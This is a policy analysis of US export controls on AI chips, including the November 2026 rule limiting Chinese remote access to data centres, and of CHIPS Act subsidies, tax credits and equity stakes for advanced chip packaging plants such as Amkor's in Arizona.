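The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled AI chip exports to almost every country. It set few limits on close allies in the top tier, capped the quantity that countries in the middle tier could import, and barred exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries. A customer in the middle tier could have received about 1,700 H100s (26.9 million TPP) a year without a licence. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but Kharon, a risk-data company, reported that BIS abandoned the rule 48 hours before that date and called it burdensome.

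Caps on quantity help against smuggling because they limit the stock of chips smugglers can draw from, even when nobody knows who the smugglers are. But they also burden every buyer in the middle tier, including those with no connection to China. In March 2026, the Trump administration considered its own volume limits, which would have simplified the process for up to 1,000 top-end chips and required buyers of 200,000 or more to invest in American data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. It did not adopt these limits in the November rule.

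The headquarters rule, in force since November 2023, extends the licence requirement for Macau and the D:5 countries to their companies' operations abroad. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another section of the regulations. Holland & Knight explains that when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the requirement had lapsed with it. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that the guidance expressly covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China.

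ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance. Exporters generally understood the headquarters rule to cover companies that received chips, not companies that used them remotely.

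The November 2026 rule keeps the headquarters test and adds tests based on the destination country and on who uses the data centre. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. BIS reviews these applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, but smugglers can switch routes faster than BIS can update the list. The five countries do not include India, which C4ADS identified as a transit country, or Japan, the declared destination in the Taiwanese case.

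Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the five-country licence if the exporter files a monthly report. The report must give the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exemption lets American cloud companies keep building in the region, and the reports give BIS a record to compare with later inspections. The exemption also favours these companies over local competitors, which have to wait for a licence to buy the same chips.

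The United Arab Emirates gets better terms than the five. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that under the July 2026 rule, the UAE's government and certain approved companies can receive chips without a licence, and BIS presumes approval for other applicants there. Singaporean companies get no such presumption. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE had agreed to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home, so the difference seems to reflect a bargain with the UAE as much as the risk of diversion.

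The table shows how the rules treat an order for 5,000 H200s. The tenants' chips count towards the new 12 million TPP limit on access.

| Buyer and location | Chinese tenants | Before November 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Not relevant | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | None | No licence | Licence, case-by-case review |
| US company in Malaysia | None | No licence | No licence, monthly report |
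| US company in Malaysia | Rent 1,000 chips | No licence | Licence, case-by-case review |
| Japanese company in Japan | Rent 1,000 chips | No licence | Licence, case-by-case review |
| Japanese company in Japan | Rent 500 chips | No licence | No licence |

### The limit on renting

Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The total is the sum of the individual chips' TPP. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just under the limit, at 11.98 million, and 758 exceed it. National Law Review has worked out the equivalents for newer hardware:

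| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit allows ordinary business use and some serious research. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. With 757 H200s, a tenant could repeat that run in about five months, but could not train a frontier model of 2026 in any useful time. Tencent had reportedly arranged to lease 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle for five years, but Oracle cancelled the deal in early November after officials raised concerns. If those were H200s, the lease would have been about 132 times the limit.

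An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, even if they are in different places and connected only digitally. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the rule on whether to combine the use of unrelated Chinese companies renting from the same operator. Three such tenants with 300 H200s each would use 14.2 million TPP together but only 4.7 million apiece. The limit also does not stop one tenant from renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. BIS should count each tenant's use across all operators, though it would need reports from all of them.

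A company can also break the regulations below 12 million TPP. BIS now says that the 2023 headquarters rule always covered chips in data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing capacity. If a Chinese tenant rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H200s, it uses only 9.5 million TPP but 60 percent of the capacity, so the 2023 rule applies. At a site with 5,000 chips, the same tenant would be below both thresholds.

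BIS advises companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly to disclose their violations voluntarily. That is hard on exporters who relied on BIS's earlier advice about rented capacity. Under BIS's broader reading, the government might also be able to allege a violation in the Megaspeed case without showing that any chips had moved to China, if Chinese customers used most of the capacity at Megaspeed's data centres.

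### What cloud companies have to find out

The exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This reverses the usual incentive for sellers to protect themselves by not asking.

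The checks also extend to the customers' customers. A licence may be necessary if a Singaporean AI company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company or to provide it with one. Holland & Knight points out that this applies even if the exporter only has reason to know of the arrangement. A cloud company may therefore have to rewrite its contracts to make tenants disclose whom they work for, which many tenants will regard as confidential.

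The obligation continues after installation. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, even if the chip stays in the same rack. Suppose a Thai operator receives 2,000 H200s under a licence and rents 700 to a Chinese company. If the tenant asks a year later for 100 more, the operator needs a new licence before it agrees. It therefore has to track each customer's capacity in TPP, as well as in dollars or chip-hours, and any changes in its customers' ownership.

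Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that filing an application by then is not enough. BIS has not defined "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP. An operator that misses the deadline faces future export restrictions, so it may have to cut off a customer if BIS has not decided on its application in time. BIS could avoid this by letting service continue while it considers an application filed in the first 30 days, provided the operator adds no capacity for the customer.

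The burden is heaviest for small cloud companies, which cannot spread the legal cost over many customers. But the companies best placed to hide Chinese tenants are often small too, and an exemption for small companies would be easy to abuse. Under the 12 million limit, operators with only a few small Chinese customers already do not need a licence, although they still have to show their suppliers that they qualify.

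### The exemption for recommender systems

Operators do not need the new data-centre licence for computing power provided only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content based on users' behaviour. The exemption excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, and the exporter has to file a report with BIS to use it. The exemption is reasonable because TikTok's feed and an online shop's suggestions need many accelerators but have little to do with frontier AI.

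The same chips can rank videos or train AI models, which makes their use hard to verify. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this company is ByteDance, which also develops large language models. An inspector who found 50,000 B200s at such a site could confirm the number of chips and the customer, but could not tell from the hardware which task the chips had been used for.

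The rule's use of the word "exclusively" lets BIS enforce the exemption by setting conditions on how exempt chips are used. BIS could require operators to keep these chips in a separate cluster, with no network connection that would allow joint training with other clusters, and to retain logs of the software that runs there. Logs can be falsified, but inspectors can examine the cluster itself. Without such a condition, the exemption could cover much of the Chinese demand that the rule is meant to restrict.

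### Who will enforce the rule

BIS expects the November rule to add only about 100 licence applications a year, but each could involve thousands of chips, several countries and a long list of tenants. The H200 and foundry policies already give BIS's staff more work. ChinaTalk reports that licence processing times have risen sharply in recent years.

Recent enforcement has been mixed. Commerce says monetary penalties for export violations are 18 times as high as under the Biden administration, and the indictments show that investigators can trace complicated transactions. But Commerce added no company to the Entity List between October 2025 and its listing of Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Suspect buyers were free to keep ordering during those 13 months, because penalties punish past violations but don't cut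 off supply as a listing does.

Political support within the Commerce Department is also in doubt. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, said it was written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and at their direction. The New York Times has reported allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions, and that a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he once led and his sons now run, will operate a Malaysian data centre for a Chinese technology company. No public finding supports these allegations. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* summarises the New York Times report alongside the joint statement on Megaspeed, which praises Lutnick's work on the investigation.

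Foreign governments could help track exported chips. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Power use can help reveal diversion because a company that has sent half its chips elsewhere will use much less electricity than its recorded imports would require. Commerce has also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which may encourage cooperation but could make governments less willing to disclose the evasion they find.

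The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS presents it as a control on the use of exported chips, which is within its traditional powers. To WilmerHale, the rule appears to extend those powers to a service that foreign companies provide. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt by giving BIS express authority over foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026) reported that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

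The act could also help with a gap in the November rule. Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese company can still rent any number of chips from a data centre in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Until it does, the rule may lead some Chinese customers to switch from data centres in Johor to ones in the United States, where American authorities can at least subpoena the operator's records.

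## Choosing packaging projects and paying for them

American chipmakers treated packaging as an afterthought for decades and sent the work to Asian countries with low wages, The Indian Express reports. This made commercial sense while packaging mostly meant wrapping a die in plastic, because the work took a lot of labor and finished chips are cheap to ship. By the time packaging became difficult and valuable, most of the plants and suppliers were in Asia. The United States now accounts for about 3 percent of the world's packaging, although American engineers helped invent advanced packaging. Subramanian Iyer, for example, developed one of the first silicon interposers at IBM.

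### What a subsidy is supposed to fix

A chip designer choosing a packager compares price, quality and delivery time. It has little reason to pay extra for a plant outside Taiwan, since a Chinese blockade would cut off its competitors too. Much of the damage would also fall on carmakers, hospitals and armed forces that had no part in the choice. Economists call such damage an externality, and it is the main argument for spending public money on packaging. There is also a coordination problem, because a packager is reluctant to build in Arizona until customers commit to using the plant, and customers are reluctant to commit before the plant exists.

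Higher costs alone are not a market failure. If packaging costs more in the United States only because wages are higher, a subsidy makes sense only if a domestic plant adds enough security to justify it. Officials therefore need to know how large the cost gap is. Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit Anchoring $640 Billion* (2026) reports that chip factories cost at least 30 percent more to build in the United States than in Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan, and up to 50 percent more than in China.

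If construction costs 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan, a plant that would cost $1 billion in Taiwan would cost $1.3 billion in the United States. The 35 percent federal tax credit would return up to $455 million, which would more than cover the $300 million difference and reduce the cost to $845 million. But the credit does not pay for wages, power or materials once the plant is running, and foreign governments subsidise their own plants. Packaging also tends to need more labour than chipmaking for each dollar of equipment.

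### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | When the company benefits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | After it reaches agreed milestones | Amkor, $407 million |
| Loan | When it borrows, with repayment later | SK hynix, up to $500 million |
| Research agreement | During a project of up to five years | Arizona State University, $100 million |
| Tax credit | After the plant goes into service | 35 percent of qualifying investment |
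| Equity stake | When the government pays for its shares | GlobalFoundries, up to $300 million for about 1 percent |
| Tariff or trade deal | When imports become dearer, or a foreign government provides finance | Japanese money for GlobalFoundries' new factories |

Grants are suited to filling a specific gap, such as the lack of a domestic plant for packaging HBM, because officials can direct the money to it. The tax credit is quicker to administer and harder for politicians to steer to a favoured company, but officials cannot refuse it to a company that would have built the plant anyway.

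Loans make a limited budget go further because Congress sets aside money only for their expected cost to the government. Up to $6 billion of the CHIPS Act's manufacturing fund can support as much as $75 billion in lending, a figure from NIST's announcement of the SK hynix award. That is 8 cents for each dollar lent, so at the average rate SK hynix's loan would use only $40 million of the fund. Loans help a company that has a sound project but can't borrow cheaply much more than one whose project has running costs that are too high.

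Commerce can fund research through "other transaction agreements", contracts that are exempt from many of the usual rules for federal grants and purchases. A packaging competition that opened in October 2024 offered $10 million to $150 million per project. Commerce favoured applicants who would share the cost but did not require them to, according to NIST's *National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP) Advanced Packaging Research and Development (R&D)*.

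### The tax credit and its deadline

Most companies that receive both the tax credit and grants get more from the credit. It covers 35 percent of qualifying investment in plants and equipment that go into service after 31 December 2025, up from 25 percent. A company that owes less tax than the credit is worth can take the difference in cash. Intel recognised $5.4 billion in credits in 2025, seven times the CHIPS Act grants it reported that year, according to the Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*.

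Companies can claim the credit only for property on which construction begins by 31 December 2026. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains the two ways to meet this condition. One is to begin significant physical work, such as pouring foundations; design, permits, site clearing and a signed contract do not count. The other is to pay or incur at least 5 percent of the property's total cost. Either way, the company must then keep the project moving, though under Treasury rules a plant started in 2026 can go into service up to ten years later.

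The deadline matters to Amkor Technology, which says it will start building the second phase of its Arizona campus in late 2027. This phase adds about $5 billion to the plan, so the credit could be worth up to $1.75 billion, more than four times Amkor's grant. To use the 5 percent test, Amkor would have to pay or incur about $250 million by the end of 2026. If the cost later rose to $6 billion, that sum would be only 4.2 percent, too little to pass the test. Amkor might also be able to argue that the second phase is part of the project it has already begun.

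Congress had not extended the deadline by late November 2026. The House bill *H.R. 3204* (May 2025) proposed a rate of 35 percent and a new deadline at the end of 2030. Two months later Congress adopted the 35 percent rate but left the deadline unchanged. Thomson Reuters reports that in August 2026 Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, jointly called for an extension. The Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) identifies the spending bill that Congress needs by 11 December as a possible route for an extension, but warns that Democrats may prefer to wait until they take the majority. Congress could then restore the credit retroactively, but until it did, a company deciding where to build could not count on the credit.

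Companies that make packaging substrates may not qualify even if they meet the deadline, because the credit is for plants whose main purpose is to make semiconductors or semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Another House bill, H.R. 6055, would extend the credit to semiconductor materials, including packaging substrates, according to Congress Docket. This would be sensible, since a packaging plant in Arizona that imports every substrate still depends on Asian suppliers.

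### From application to payment

The CHIPS Act requires a company seeking a manufacturing grant to have an offer of state or local incentives and commitments from colleges or other institutions to train workers, according to Mondaq's *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities*. The company must also promise to invest in its workers and the community. "Foreign entities of concern", which include companies controlled by the Chinese government, cannot apply. Mondaq lists two open competitions, one for materials and equipment plants and one for research. A substrate maker could apply to the first, but neither is meant for a new commercial packaging plant.

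Amkor applied under an earlier competition for commercial plants. In July 2024 it signed a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms with Commerce, and NIST announced a proposed grant of up to $400 million and a possible loan of about $200 million. Officials then carried out due diligence (checks on the company and its project). The final award followed on 20 December, with a grant of up to $407 million. SK hynix completed the same steps between August and December 2024.

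After signing the final award, Commerce pays the grant by reimbursing capital spending as the company completes milestones for construction, technology, production and sales, and the company files financial and progress reports, according to NIST. This protects taxpayers if a plant stalls or cannot find customers. But the company has to finance each stage first, so such a grant is of limited use to a small company short of cash.

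The act also limits what recipients can do in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for ten years after an award. Under Commerce's 2023 rule, a recipient may not expand an advanced plant's capacity there by more than 5 percent. The limit is 10 percent for plants that make older kinds of chips, and a recipient may build a new one only if at least 85 percent of its output goes into products used in the host country. The rule counts packaging as manufacturing, so the limits affect Amkor, which has a plant in Shanghai, and SK hynix, which makes and packages memory in China. Commerce can take back the whole grant if a company breaks these limits. The tax credit has a similar ten-year condition, so a company that turns down a grant but claims the credit is still restricted.

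### The packaging awards

The amounts for manufacturing come mainly from two NIST sources, *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success* and its updated list, *CHIPS Program Office Awards*. Intel, GlobalFoundries, Infinera and Analog Devices each have a single award for several kinds of work, so the table gives each award's total.

| Recipient | Amount | Packaging purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
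| Amkor, Arizona | $407 million | Advanced packaging and test plant | Final award; under construction |
| SK hynix, Indiana | $458 million and a loan of up to $500 million | HBM packaging and research | Final award; production planned for late 2028 |
| Intel, four states | Part of $7.865 billion | Advanced packaging in New Mexico | Final award; government took shares in 2025 |
| GlobalFoundries, New York and Vermont | Part of $1.575 billion | Optical packaging, joining dies, silicon interposers | Final award; amended October 2026 |
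| Absolics, Georgia | $75 million | Glass substrates | Final award; samples in testing |
| Infinera, Pennsylvania and California | Part of $93 million | Packaging and testing of optical chips | Final award |
| Powerex, Pennsylvania | $3 million | Power modules for industry and defence | Final award |
| Analog Devices, Massachusetts | Part of $105 million | Packaging for defence, space and commercial uses | Preliminary terms under President Biden |

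Amkor, SK hynix, Absolics and Powerex received awards entirely for packaging. Their grants add up to $943 million, or about 2.4 percent of the $39 billion manufacturing fund. Packaging's share is actually higher because part of the Intel and GlobalFoundries money also pays for it, but chip factories clearly received most of the fund.

The projects are most useful for AI in combination. TSMC already makes dies in Arizona, and Amkor will be able to assemble packages there once its plant is running. SK hynix's plant will do only the back-end work on HBM, so the memory dies will still have to come from elsewhere. More recently, in October 2026, Commerce redirected up to $955 million of GlobalFoundries' award towards optical chips, silicon-germanium and advanced packaging, including what would be the first American source of silicon interposers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M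 in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*.

Absolics is technically the riskiest of these projects. Glass substrates warp less than plastic ones, but they crack easily, and early production runs in Georgia broke hundreds of panels every couple of days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined*. The company first planned mass production for 2024. By July 2026 its samples were in reliability tests in Taiwan, and no commercial product used them. The Korea Herald's *Korea's hidden AI race is made of glass* (2026) cites an analyst at the industry group SEMI who said the industry was unlikely to make glass substrates in meaningful volume before about 2028. Commerce can justify a modest grant for this kind of risk, but should not count on Absolics to supply the other American plants when they open.

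### How much the grant matters to Amkor

In November 2023, Amkor announced a plan to spend $2 billion in Arizona, with Apple as its first and largest customer, Asia Times reported. Amkor later raised the figure to $7 billion and then, in September 2026, to $12 billion, but its grant stayed the same.

| Planned investment | Grant as a share | Maximum tax credit at 35 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 20 percent | $0.7 billion |
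| $7 billion | 5.8 percent | $2.45 billion |
| $12 billion | 3.4 percent | $4.2 billion |

The last column assumes that all the spending qualifies, which is unlikely, and that the second phase meets the construction deadline. Even so, the credit is probably worth several times as much as the grant. Customers' money also matters. Zonebourse's *Un bilan contrasté par Amkor dont la dynamique reste positive* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects Nvidia to pay Amkor about $3 billion in advance in 2027. NIST's *CHIPS For America Awards in Arizona* could mislead an analyst because its project description mentions "up to $900 million" for Amkor, but it lists the award as $407 million.

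Officials can argue that the grant helped start a plant that customers then wanted Amkor to enlarge. Sceptics can reply that a company able to plan another $10 billion without a bigger grant probably didn't need the first $407 million. The value of the grant depends on how likely Amkor was to build without it. The grant produced an expected $500 million of additional investment if that chance was 75 percent, and $1.5 billion if it was 25 percent. Nobody outside Amkor can know the actual chance, but Commerce could have asked for the company's internal comparison of Arizona with its Asian sites before setting the amount.

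### Research and the collapse of Natcast

New packaging methods face a further market failure. A university or startup may show that a process works in a laboratory but cannot afford a production line to prove it on, and a busy packager will not stop its own line for an outsider's experiment. If the experiment succeeds, competitors can also copy some of what the inventor paid to learn.

The Commerce Department created the NAPMP to deal with this. In November 2023, the department planned to spend about $3 billion on a shared pilot plant, workforce training, and research into substrates, equipment, cooling, optical connections and design tools. According to NIST's *CHIPS for America Releases Vision for Approximately $3 Billion National Advanced Packaging*, the aim was for the United States to both make and package the most advanced chips within a decade, in an industry able to survive without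 subsidies.

The first competition was for substrates. Commerce received more than 100 concept papers, invited eight teams to submit full applications, and awarded three of them $100 million each. Absolics is working on glass substrates and Applied Materials on silicon ones. Arizona State University is developing fan-out packaging, which spreads a die's connections over an area larger than the die. The university is testing it on 300-millimetre wafers and on 600-millimetre panels, which could hold more packages.

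Commerce finalised these awards on 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office, as part of a package worth $1.4 billion. The other $1.1 billion, more than the four packaging-only manufacturing grants combined, was for the nonprofit Natcast to run packaging operations at a new research centre in Tempe, Arizona. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces $1.4 Billion in Final Awards* describes a pilot line where researchers and companies could develop new processes and prepare them for mass production. Natcast lost the money when Lutnick declared the award illegal in August 2025, and the government never built the centre.

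Iyer led the NAPMP and drew up the plan for the centre before returning to the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2024. He told The Indian Express that the administration had "thrown the baby out with the bathwater" and left the country even more dependent on TSMC. An administration official replied that nine packaging manufacturing projects had received CHIPS Act funding and that Commerce was evaluating important research projects. This does not address Iyer's criticism, because most of the manufacturing awards date from the Biden administration and factories that use established processes do not give inventors a place to test new ones.

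The administration has since offered research money to individual companies. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent offering Multibeam up to $140 million to develop ways of stacking and connecting chips, and Thintronics up to $50 million to develop insulating materials. GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million to put optical connections beside AI processors, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The three offers total less than half of Natcast's award, and Commerce must still complete its checks before making them final. GlobalFoundries also has a final research award of up to $375 million, mainly for quantum computing but partly for packaging.

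Private companies are filling some of the gap. Applied Materials is building a $5 billion research facility in Silicon Valley with partners, and the Japanese chemical company Resonac has formed a 12-company consortium with a pilot line nearby. These companies will favour projects that help their own businesses, so an outsider with a competing material may struggle to get access to the facilities.

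Patrick Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, argued that the government should have based the Arizona project at an existing research site instead of starting from nothing. Iyer, who had not chosen the site, agreed. Commerce could still act on that criticism by paying an established laboratory to open a packaging line to outside users. Even if Lutnick was right about Natcast's legal status, that would justify replacing the operator but not dropping the project.

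### Whether companies would have built anyway

The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that Congress should let the tax credit expire. When the CHIPS Act passed, congressional estimators expected the credit to cost $24.3 billion. Official estimates now imply more than $70 billion, and Cato thinks a permanent credit would cost between $125 billion and $325 billion over ten years. Intel accounts for two-thirds of the $14.7 billion in credits that companies have disclosed separately. Cato also objects that Congress is subsidising AI data centres through the credit while some of its members are trying to restrain them.

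Cato mainly argues that companies would have made most of these investments without help. Private construction of computer, electronics and electrical factories had risen from an annual rate of $7 billion in early 2021 to $45 billion by the month the act became law. The figures include battery plants, but TSMC, Samsung, Texas Instruments and Intel had all announced or started large chip factories before then. Cato also cites Jack Salmon, who found that 65 percent of the grant money he could match to projects went to ones announced before the act became law.

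The prospect of subsidies may have influenced even companies that announced factories before the CHIPS Act passed. The first Trump administration conceived the act partly as a way to attract TSMC, according to Hindustan Times' *How Trump Will Decide Which Chips Act Companies Must Give Up Equity*, so TSMC may have expected help when it announced its Arizona factory in 2020. Cato argues that a company expecting a subsidy should have waited, because the act's tax credit excluded spending before it passed. That is a fair point about the credit, but a company could also start early to strengthen its claim to a grant for later phases.

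The evidence that companies would have built without subsidies is also weaker for packaging plants than for chip factories. Amkor announced its Arizona plant more than a year after the act passed, and SK hynix announced its Indiana plant in April 2024. TSMC began building chip factories in Arizona well before either announcement but continued to package the dies in Taiwan. Strong demand gives companies a reason to add packaging capacity, but not much reason to add it in the United States. Subsidies are therefore easier to defend for packaging plants than for chip factories that companies had already decided to build. The tax credit covers both at the same rate. Congress could cut the credit's cost by reducing the rate for chip factories and keeping it at 35 percent for packaging and HBM.

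### Equity instead of grants

Lutnick complained in August 2025 that the Biden administration had been giving chipmakers "money for free", and said the government should get shares in return. That month the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, as Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private* reports. Most of the $8.9 billion was grant money Intel had won but not yet received. Commerce now requires a minority stake from companies that receive its new research awards. In October 2026 it made non-voting shares a condition of another $389 million in awards, according to CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*.

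Shares let taxpayers profit if a company does well. But if the government pays the market price for them, the company's existing owners give up as much value as they receive, and building in the United States costs the company as much as before. GlobalFoundries gave the government about 1 percent of the company in exchange for its research money, according to Electronics360's *GF gets CHIPS Act funding to accelerate silicon photonics R&D* (2026). That implies the whole company is worth about $30 billion. If its market value is similar, the government has made an investment and given hardly any subsidy.

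Government equity stakes are best suited to companies that have trouble raising money, such as a startup with an unproven packaging process. They are unlikely to persuade a rich foreign company to move a plant. TSMC executives held preliminary discussions about returning the company's subsidies if Washington asked for shares, Hindustan Times reports, and an official then said the government did not want stakes in TSMC or Micron because both were increasing their American investments. Lutnick overstated how generous the earlier grants had been, since the law already required recipients to share profits above certain levels.

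Critics quoted in 鉅亨網's *美商務部宣布撥款8.74億美元給7家科技公司 並要求股權回報* fear that government shareholdings will blur the line between regulating companies and running them. Commerce has a particular conflict because it also licenses chip sales to China, and refusing a license could lower the value of the shares it holds. Giving up voting rights does not resolve this conflict, but an independent trustee could hold the shares and keep Commerce officials out of decisions about selling them.

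### Tariffs and trade deals

A tariff on imported chips would encourage domestic packaging without a payment from the Treasury. The incentive could be powerful because the tariff would apply to the value of the whole chip. A 25 percent tariff on a $25,000 accelerator would be $6,250, while its packaging may cost about $500. If bare dies faced a much lower duty, importers would be willing to pay several times the Taiwanese price for packaging in Arizona.

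The present 25 percent tariff has little of this effect, because it exempts chips for American data centres. Tech Times notes that the January 2026 proclamation also ordered a report by 1 July that could lead to much wider tariffs. President Trump had earlier spoken of a roughly 100 percent tariff that would exempt companies investing more in the United States. But TSMC does not plan to use CoWoS in Arizona until 2028 or 2029. Until American plants can handle the volume, a broad tariff would mostly raise the price of compute for American AI companies. If the administration wants a broad tariff, it should announce a fixed starting date several years ahead, so companies have time to build plants.

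Trade deals can bring in foreign money directly. ExecutiveGov reports that Japan will provide up to $21 billion for two factories at GlobalFoundries' site in New York under an agreement with the United States. The first should open in 2029, and each could eventually produce about 900,000 wafers a year. These factories will make chips, while GlobalFoundries' amended CHIPS Act award funds its interposers and packaging. American officials could ask for packaging plants in future deals, but a foreign government that pays for a plant will expect its own companies to benefit.

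## Bringing packaging plants into production

A packaging plant needs eight things at once to finish AI accelerators. Public funding can pay for some of them directly but has little effect on others.

| Requirement | What it involves | What a grant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom | Filtered air, because dust can ruin a microbump joint | Pay for it |
| Tools | Machines for bonding, moulding, inspection and testing | Pay for them |
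| Substrates | The bases under the interposers, mostly from Asia | Help a supplier build a plant |
| HBM | Stacks from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron | Help a supplier build a plant |
| Trained staff | Technicians, and engineers who have run such a line before | Pay for training, but not experience |
| Customer qualification | Tests of the customer's own chip, made on the new line | Very little |
| Adequate yield | Nearly every package has to work | Pay for trial runs |
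| Committed orders | Enough work to keep the line busy | Very little, unless the government is a customer |

### From a finished building to finished chips

TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona chip factory in 2025 but is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Between those dates, engineers install the equipment and adjust it until it makes usable chips consistently, and customers qualify their designs on the new line. Packaging plants go through the same stages, usually faster. One standard reliability test runs sample chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. If chips fail, engineers may have to change the process and test again.

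Whether customers will want to use a new plant depends largely on its yield, and TSMC's is hard to match. 周 (2026) reports in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* that TSMC's yield on large CoWoS packages is over 98 percent. When a package fails, the customer can lose the processor dies and memory inside it. If a new plant charged TSMC's price but only 90 percent of its packages worked, and nothing in the failed ones could be saved, each working accelerator would cost the customer about 9 percent more in components. Because packaging is only about 15 percent of component spending, the plant would have to cut its price by more than half to compensate.

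Experienced companies also have trouble starting new production. Amkor's computing business grew by about 25 percent in the third quarter of 2026, less than the 30 percent management had expected, because new production increased slowly, Zonebourse reports. In April, Amkor also warned of shortages of advanced silicon and substrates, according to MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Amkor will need more than 3,500 employees in Arizona, and TSMC is hiring similar workers in the same metropolitan area.

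### Amkor's Arizona campus

When Amkor announced its original $2 billion plan in November 2023, it expected to start production in Peoria, near Phoenix, within two to three years. In 2025 it enlarged the project, moved it to a bigger site and broke ground. By March 2026 it had planned a first phase with capacity for about 25,000 wafers a month. At that point it expected to finish the building around mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Details $7B Arizona Expansion, Advanced Packaging Push*. Two months later it added 67 acres to its 104-acre site but gave no budget or schedule for using them (Evertiq's *Amkor acquires additional land in Arizona to expand advanced packaging campus* (2026)).

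TSMC agreed in October 2024 to buy packaging and testing services from the plant, in a memorandum of understanding announced by Amkor and TSMC (2024). In April 2026 the companies were still discussing which technologies Amkor could offer, and TSMC's Kevin Zhang said there were "still some moving parts", according to Reuters' *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (2026). On 16 June they announced a ten-year agreement that sets out a framework for TSMC to buy Amkor's services. The statement from TSMC and Amkor (2026) gives no volumes, prices or dates, and does not specify whether TSMC must buy a minimum amount.

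Nvidia's July agreement was more concrete because it included a prepayment. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the prepayment at $1.5 billion, but Amkor (2026) uses that figure for the whole packaging and development agreement and does not give the size of the prepayment. In October Nvidia committed another $1.3 billion for Amkor's capacity in South Korea. Amkor puts the agreements in the two countries at $3 billion in total, slightly more than the two announced figures combined. The $3 billion in prepayments that JPMorgan expects in 2027 is therefore probably not all for Arizona.

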